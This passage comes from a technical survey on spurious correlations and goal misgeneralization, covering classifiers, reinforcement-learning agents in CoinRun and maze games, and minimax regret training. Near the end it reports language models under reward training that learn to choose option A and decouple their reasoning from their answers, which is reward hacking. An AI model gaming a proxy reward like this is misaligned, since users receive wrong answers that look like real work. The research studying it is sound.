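where f(x_i) is the network's output, b_i is an adjustable quantity that belongs to that example alone, and λ controls how much it counts. Training can fit an unusual example by changing its b_i, which leaves the network with less reason to learn from it. In effect, the exceptions are memorised outside the network. The researchers then remove these added quantities, find the examples that the network gets wrong, and continue training with extra weight on them.

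Another approach is to look for the exceptions very early in training. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, prove for a simple two-layer network that a spurious feature's early influence on the output grows in proportion to

s² (n_1 − n_2) / n,

where s is the strength of the feature, n_1 and n_2 are the numbers of examples in each class that have it, and n is the size of the dataset. If the proxy is strong enough, ordinary and contradicting examples soon receive different outputs. The researchers sort the examples into clusters by output and then sample more often from the smaller clusters. Like the head start that Fazla and Hashemi described, this early influence depends on shares rather than counts, so more data from the same distribution wouldn't reduce it.

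*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) combines this idea with last-layer retraining. The method ranks the held-out examples in each class by loss, then retrains the last layer on equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss examples. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the examples with the highest losses were more likely to come from minority groups.

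Mislabelled examples have high losses too, which could be a serious problem when real exceptions are rare. In the earlier example with 1% labelling errors, 91% of the labels that contradicted the proxy were wrong, so giving all those examples extra weight would mostly amplify errors.

Choosing a model is also difficult without group labels. Li and colleagues stop training when accuracy is most similar across the classes, which they can measure from ordinary labels. They prove that if all the groups have similar accuracy, the classes must too. The reverse isn't true, since two classes can have the same accuracy while each contains a small group that the network gets wrong. Still, the criterion worked well on the four datasets they tested.

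### Choosing which examples to label

Sometimes unlabelled examples are plentiful but labels are expensive. Active learning uses a partly trained network to choose which examples people should label next, usually those the network is least certain about. If these tend to be contradicting examples, then contradicting examples will make up a larger share of the labelled data than of the original pool.

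Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, argue that this approach fails when there is a strong proxy. A network that has learned to label birds by their background will confidently classify a gull in a forest as a landbird, so the approach won't select that image for labelling. It will instead select examples near the network's decision boundary, many of which the network already classifies correctly. They illustrate this with a max-margin classifier that has one core and one spurious feature. When the two features are correlated, the classifier is confidently wrong about a large region that contains hardly any training examples.

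Earlier experiments had shown the opposite for pretrained networks. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) compared labeling Waterbirds images the network was uncertain about with labeling images chosen at random. With a pretrained network, the uncertain images included many more birds on unusual backgrounds than a random selection would have. The network's final accuracy on those birds was about 25 points higher than with random selection, and it needed only a fifth as many labels to match random selection's final accuracy. Networks without pretraining gained nothing or did worse.

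A likely reason is that pretrained networks represent the bird and the background separately. Tamkin and colleagues found that a linear classifier could distinguish the four combinations of bird and background much better when it used a pretrained network's features. If a network detects both a gull and a forest, the conflicting evidence should make its prediction less certain.

Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues' own results are less negative than their argument. On coloured digits, choosing the examples the model was most uncertain about reached 60% worst-group accuracy with about 350 labels, while random selection never did. Uncertainty-based selection therefore finds some contradicting examples, though not efficiently.

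Their own method reached 60% with about 67 labels. It uses information about where each example came from, such as the camera or the region, and selects examples to label from the source with the highest average uncertainty. Averaging helps because the network tends to be more uncertain about contradicting examples on average, even if it is confidently wrong about many of them. But in this test, one of the four sources contained all the contradicting examples and nothing else. When the researchers mixed ordinary and contradicting examples within each source, the method's advantage over others shrank.

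## Rare contradicting situations in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a contradicting example is a situation where pursuing the proxy earns less reward than pursuing the goal. The reward gives an agent less information than a label gives a classifier. The label on a photograph of a gull in a forest is the right answer, but an agent that runs past a coin gets no reward, and it can learn what it missed only if it sometimes reaches the coin. In some games, agents have learned the goal when only a small share of situations were contradicting, but the share they need varies widely between tasks.

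### How often and how far the coin moves

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random in some levels, instead of always at the end. Random placement in just 2% of levels, the smallest nonzero share they tried, made agents much less likely to miss the coin and run to the end in new levels. Larger shares helped more. With their usual training set of 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000. Some of those coins would have been in the agent's path anyway, so fewer than 2,000 levels contradicted the rule of running right.

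In a maze game where a mouse had to find a piece of cheese, the researchers varied how far the reward moved instead of how often. Agents trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner learned to go to that corner and ignore cheese elsewhere. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

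The exact corner was a poor proxy in most of these runs. If the region were a square of 16 open cells, for example, the cheese would be outside the corner cell in 15 of every 16 mazes. But an agent could still succeed in all of them by going to the upper right and then looking for cheese nearby, so examples that contradict one proxy can be consistent with a slightly broader one.

Shah and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they replicated the CoinRun experiment. They trained agents with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and these agents collected coins throughout new levels. The coin's position varied in steps of 10% of the level's length, so it was at the very end in only about a third of the training levels. The experiment therefore shows that the coin doesn't have to move far, but it doesn't show that moving the coin in only a few training levels would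 be enough.

The results may differ between the games because an agent in CoinRun passes most of the level on its way to the end. A rule such as "run right until a coin appears, then get it" would work for coins in the last fifth of the level and most coins before that. In the maze, the corresponding rule works only near the corner.

The replication also included agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level. Their levels came from a pool of nearly 100 million, about a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues used, but the agents still typically ignored coins in the middle of the level. Making the coin invisible hardly changed their scores. The two studies used different networks and training methods, and the agents may not have visited the whole pool, but the result is some evidence that more levels of the same kind don't correct an agent's reliance on a perfectly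 correlated proxy.

### Situations that agents seldom reach

Training can also leave out contradicting situations because episodes end too early. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster, so shields are useful only while monsters remain.

The researchers trained some agents on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested them on 200-step episodes. These agents kept prioritizing shields over apples even after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200-step episodes.

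Every agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which time its performance had stopped improving. For the agents with short, 25-step episodes, that is at least 120 million episodes. These agents had received rewards for apples and never for shields, so they had information that distinguished the goal from the proxy. But always preferring shields reduced their reward only slightly in such a short episode, so more short episodes were unlikely to change that preference.

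An agent can also change its own training distribution. In a third game, the reward came from chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first the agent chopped so few trees that chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down every tree in most copies of the game, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. The agent's growing skill changed the situations in its training data, even though the data was collected the same way throughout. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, the forest never recovered.

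### When pursuing the proxy is nearly optimal

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues analysed how rare contradicting levels can be before training may fail to rule out a proxy. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions, by their return, the total reward in a level with later rewards counting slightly less. They define two kinds of level:

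- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return for the goal.

For example, suppose the goal is for a mouse to find cheese in a maze, and the proxy is to reach the top left corner. A maze with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there gets the maximum proxy reward but no reward for the goal.

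The share of distinguishing levels in training is α, which plays the same role as the contradiction rate ε. The added quantity C measures how much the proxy can cost in such a level. Training rarely finds the very best policy, so let t be its tolerance, meaning that training may end with any policy whose average return is within t of the best. The paper's first theorem assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1. It states that if

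α ≤ t,

then at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy in every level. If a share β of levels are distinguishing after deployment, that policy's average return there is more than βC below the best possible.

The policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance.

Suppose the best possible return in every level is 1, and going to the corner earns 0 when the cheese is elsewhere. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels (α = 1%), a policy that always goes to the corner averages 0.99 in training. Training with a tolerance of 0.02, which accepts any policy whose average return is within 0.02 of the best, could end with this policy. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of levels after deployment, the same policy averages 0.1.

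Generating ten times as many levels would leave the training averages at 0.99 for the proxy and 1 for the goal. More training could still help by reducing the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.005, the policy that always goes to the corner would no longer qualify, but a policy that finds the cheese in half the distinguishing levels still would.

The theorem shows that training can end with the proxy, but whether it does depends on the agent's inductive bias, which the theorem leaves out.

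### Thousands of contradicting levels

To see what happens in practice, the researchers trained agents on three games set in small mazes:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the reward is for reaching the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the top left corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the reward is again for the cheese, and the proxy is to reach a dish that usually sits in the same square. Reaching the dish alone ends the episode.
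- In Keys and Chests, the reward is for opening chests, each of which uses up a key, and the proxy is to collect keys. Most training levels have three keys and ten chests, so every key is useful. Distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests.

Ordinary training, called domain randomisation, draws new levels at random throughout. The researchers varied α from 0.001% to 10% and tested the agents on levels from the distinguishing generator. Agents pursued the proxy until α reached about 10% in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Below those shares, they still did well in ordinary levels.

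These small shares amount to many levels. Each training cycle ran 256 new levels for 128 steps each, so the 200 million steps of training in the two cheese games covered about 1.56 million levels, and the 400 million steps in Keys and Chests covered about 3.13 million. The table shows how many of these came from the distinguishing generator.

| Share α | Each cheese game | Keys and Chests |
|---|---|---|
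| 0.001% | 16 | 31 |
| 0.01% | 156 | 313 |
| 0.1% | 1,563 | 3,125 |
| 1% | 15,625 | 31,250 |
| 10% | 156,250 | 312,500 |

Roughly 15,600 contradicting levels were not enough in Cheese in the Corner, whereas about 2,000 levels with moved coins greatly improved the CoinRun agent, although that agent could revisit its levels. This shows that no single number of contradictions is enough for every task, but the two games differ in many ways, so it doesn't show which difference matters.

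Several things probably made the distinguishing levels less effective. When α is 0.1%, about 77% of training cycles contain no distinguishing level, and most of the others contain only one among 256 levels. An agent that heads straight for the corner also rarely comes across cheese elsewhere, so it gets little reward to reinforce a different route.

A level in Keys and Chests can also contradict the proxy only weakly, because pursuing the proxy there loses little reward. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by only 0.1%, so a 20-step detour for unneeded keys lowers a chest's value by about 2%, unless the agent runs out of time.

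The researchers also tested the effect of the proxy's prominence in Cheese on a Dish. In the main experiments, the agent's input marked the dish's position six times and the cheese's once. When it marked each once, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small values of α. The extra copies of the dish made agents much more likely to pursue it, although the share of distinguishing levels was the same. The 1% threshold in this game therefore depends partly on how the researchers encoded the maze.

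Agents can also learn the goal in some places and not others. The researchers tested one agent from each Cheese in the Corner training setting on the same maze, with the cheese in 122 different positions. With a higher α, agents found the cheese in more positions, but some still missed it in certain positions.

### Training for longer

Ordinary training keeps generating new levels, so training for longer provides more data from the same distribution. The researchers tested this in Cheese on a Dish by extending ordinary training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion, with three runs for each setting. When α was 0.1%, the additional data and training gradually moved the agents from pursuing the dish, an imperfect proxy, to pursuing the goal.

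At lower values of α, further training brought diminishing returns. After 1.5 billion steps, the agents were still less robust than agents trained for 200 million steps with most of the methods that search for difficult levels.

It isn't clear whether the share or the number of distinguishing levels made the difference. At an α of 0.1%, 1.5 billion steps include about 11,700 distinguishing levels. This is close to the 15,600 that were enough in 200 million steps at 1%, which suggests that the number mattered. At 0.01%, the longer run includes only about 1,200, fewer than the 1,600 that had failed in the shorter run at 0.1%. Reaching 15,600 at 0.01% would take about 20 billion steps. The failures at lower shares are therefore consistent with training in this game needing roughly ten thousand distinguishing levels, whatever their share.

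Longer training also means more updates to the network, so the extra levels may not be the only cause of the improvement. A run that repeated a fixed set of levels for 1.5 billion steps would help separate the two effects.

### Searching for levels where the agent does badly

Another approach is to search for the rare levels and train on them more often. The method in the paper uses regret, which is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets:

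regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where θ is the level, π is the agent's policy and V is the return. Minimax expected regret training looks for the policy that minimises the worst average regret over all possible distributions of levels:

minimise over π: max over Λ of regret(π, Λ),

where Λ is a distribution of levels. An algorithm called the adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on them. If the agent ignores the cheese, its regret is highest in levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary selects more of those. This resembles group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group, but nobody has to identify the proxy or sort the levels into groups.

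The paper's second theorem states that any policy within t of the minimax optimum is also within t of the best possible return under every distribution of levels, however rare the distinguishing levels were in training. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret everywhere, so the minimax optimum is zero. In the earlier example, the policy that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 when the cheese is elsewhere. The adversary could choose only such levels, so the policy's worst-case regret is at least 1, far above the tolerance of 0.02.

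An adversary that selected levels for low return instead of high regret would choose levels that no agent could solve. When this was tried in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored levels for most training distributions were mazes with no path to the cheese. The agents didn't learn to do well even in ordinary levels.

In practice, the adversary has to find high-regret levels by sampling. One method, robust prioritised level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It repeatedly draws new levels from the training distribution, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest estimates for training. Levels that the agent has mastered drop out of the store, but a distinguishing level can stay for as long as the agent fails at it.

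A more flexible method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits couldn't move the cheese or the dish, or change the number of keys and chests. So ACCEL could make many variants of a distinguishing level but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return. The practical version uses the highest return from any earlier attempt at the level. The experiments also include an oracle version, which calculates the true maximum by searching for the best route through each maze.

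In Cheese in the Corner, both methods produced agents that pursued the cheese when α was 1%, a share at which ordinary training failed. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three games at every positive α tested, down to 0.001%. At that share, the generator should have supplied only about 16 distinguishing levels in each cheese game, roughly a thousandth of the number with which ordinary training failed in Cheese in the Corner. A few such levels can therefore be enough if the training method finds them, keeps them and makes variants of them.

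The practical versions were less reliable. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical regret estimate did worse than ordinary training. An agent rarely achieves a high return by chance in a level with only three chests, so the best return so far can be far below the best possible return. The level then appears to have little regret, and the adversary doesn't select it. The researchers suggest that ACCEL's extra flexibility made the problem worse by allowing bad estimates to mislead it more.

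Both theorems also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels, which the researchers acknowledge may be false. If some rare levels wrongly rewarded the corner, an agent that went for the cheese would have high regret there, and the adversary would select those levels too. Giving extra weight to mislabelled photographs carries the same danger.

The guarantee is also weaker when the agent can't see the whole level. If two mazes look identical at the start but require opposite moves, no policy can do well in both, so some regret always remains. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows that the adversary may then keep choosing levels where no further improvement is possible, while the agent stops improving in others. The paper proposes a refined objective that lets the agent keep learning in those other levels.

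When α is zero, an adversary that only selects or slightly alters ordinary levels has no distinguishing levels to find. ACCEL still succeeded when Abdel Sadek and colleagues let its edits move the cheese and the dish or change whether keys or chests were scarce. But those edits create levels that the training distribution never produces, so this success doesn't show that more data from the same distribution can correct a perfect proxy. Someone also has to make sure that the edits can vary the right thing, because an editor that could only move walls would never reveal that the mouse was ignoring the cheese.

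### Language models trained with rewards

Recent experiments have found similar failures in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 of them. In one version, the correct answer was always option A, so "choose A" was a perfect proxy. In the other, they shuffled the options.

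On new questions with shuffled options, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 82% after the shuffled training and 31% after the biased training, which left it choosing A 94% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems after the biased training, even though their training rewards did not favor doing so. Size was not the only factor, since the Llama model was larger than some of the models that did so.

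Some models could still do the mathematics. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reasoned its way to the correct answer but chose a wrong option in about 66% of cases, as judged by another language model. The figure was 19% under a stricter automatic check that looked for the correct number in the reasoning.

The researchers then trained the biased models for another 200 steps with shuffled options, so that A was wrong about three-quarters of the time. Some models recovered almost completely on the mathematics questions, while others still chose A too often. On 50 questions about other subjects, two of the three copies of the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still chose A about 84% of the time. Copies trained only on shuffled options chose A 24% to 32% of the time. The test was small, but it suggests that contradicting examples can correct a proxy on one kind of question without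 removing it from others.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) directly varied the contradiction rate for language-model agents that could use tools such as a search engine. Some training prompts contained an irrelevant formatting cue, and the experiment changed what share of these prompts called for a search. When the share was at least 80%, the agents learned to search whenever they saw the cue, even for mathematics problems. At 70% or below, the habit largely disappeared. It is not yet known whether the same threshold applies to other cues or longer training.

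A contradiction rate of 20% among the prompts with the cue was therefore not enough, although 2% made a large difference in CoinRun. This is possibly because an agent can search unnecessarily and still solve the problem. It then gets the same reward, so the example doesn't contradict the habit. Consistent with this explanation, adding a reward for using tools only when necessary reduced the cue's influence to almost nothing without lowering accuracy.

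The order of training may also help explain why some of Mishra and colleagues' models kept choosing A. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape, then trained copies of them to find a different object. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features the new object lacked.

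If the two objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agents' preference for it, and they learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent that had learned to find red crosses could keep relying on red when the target became a red diamond, and so learn little about diamonds. With such objects, reversing the two stages could significantly change an agent's final preferences, even though the tasks and number of training steps were the same.
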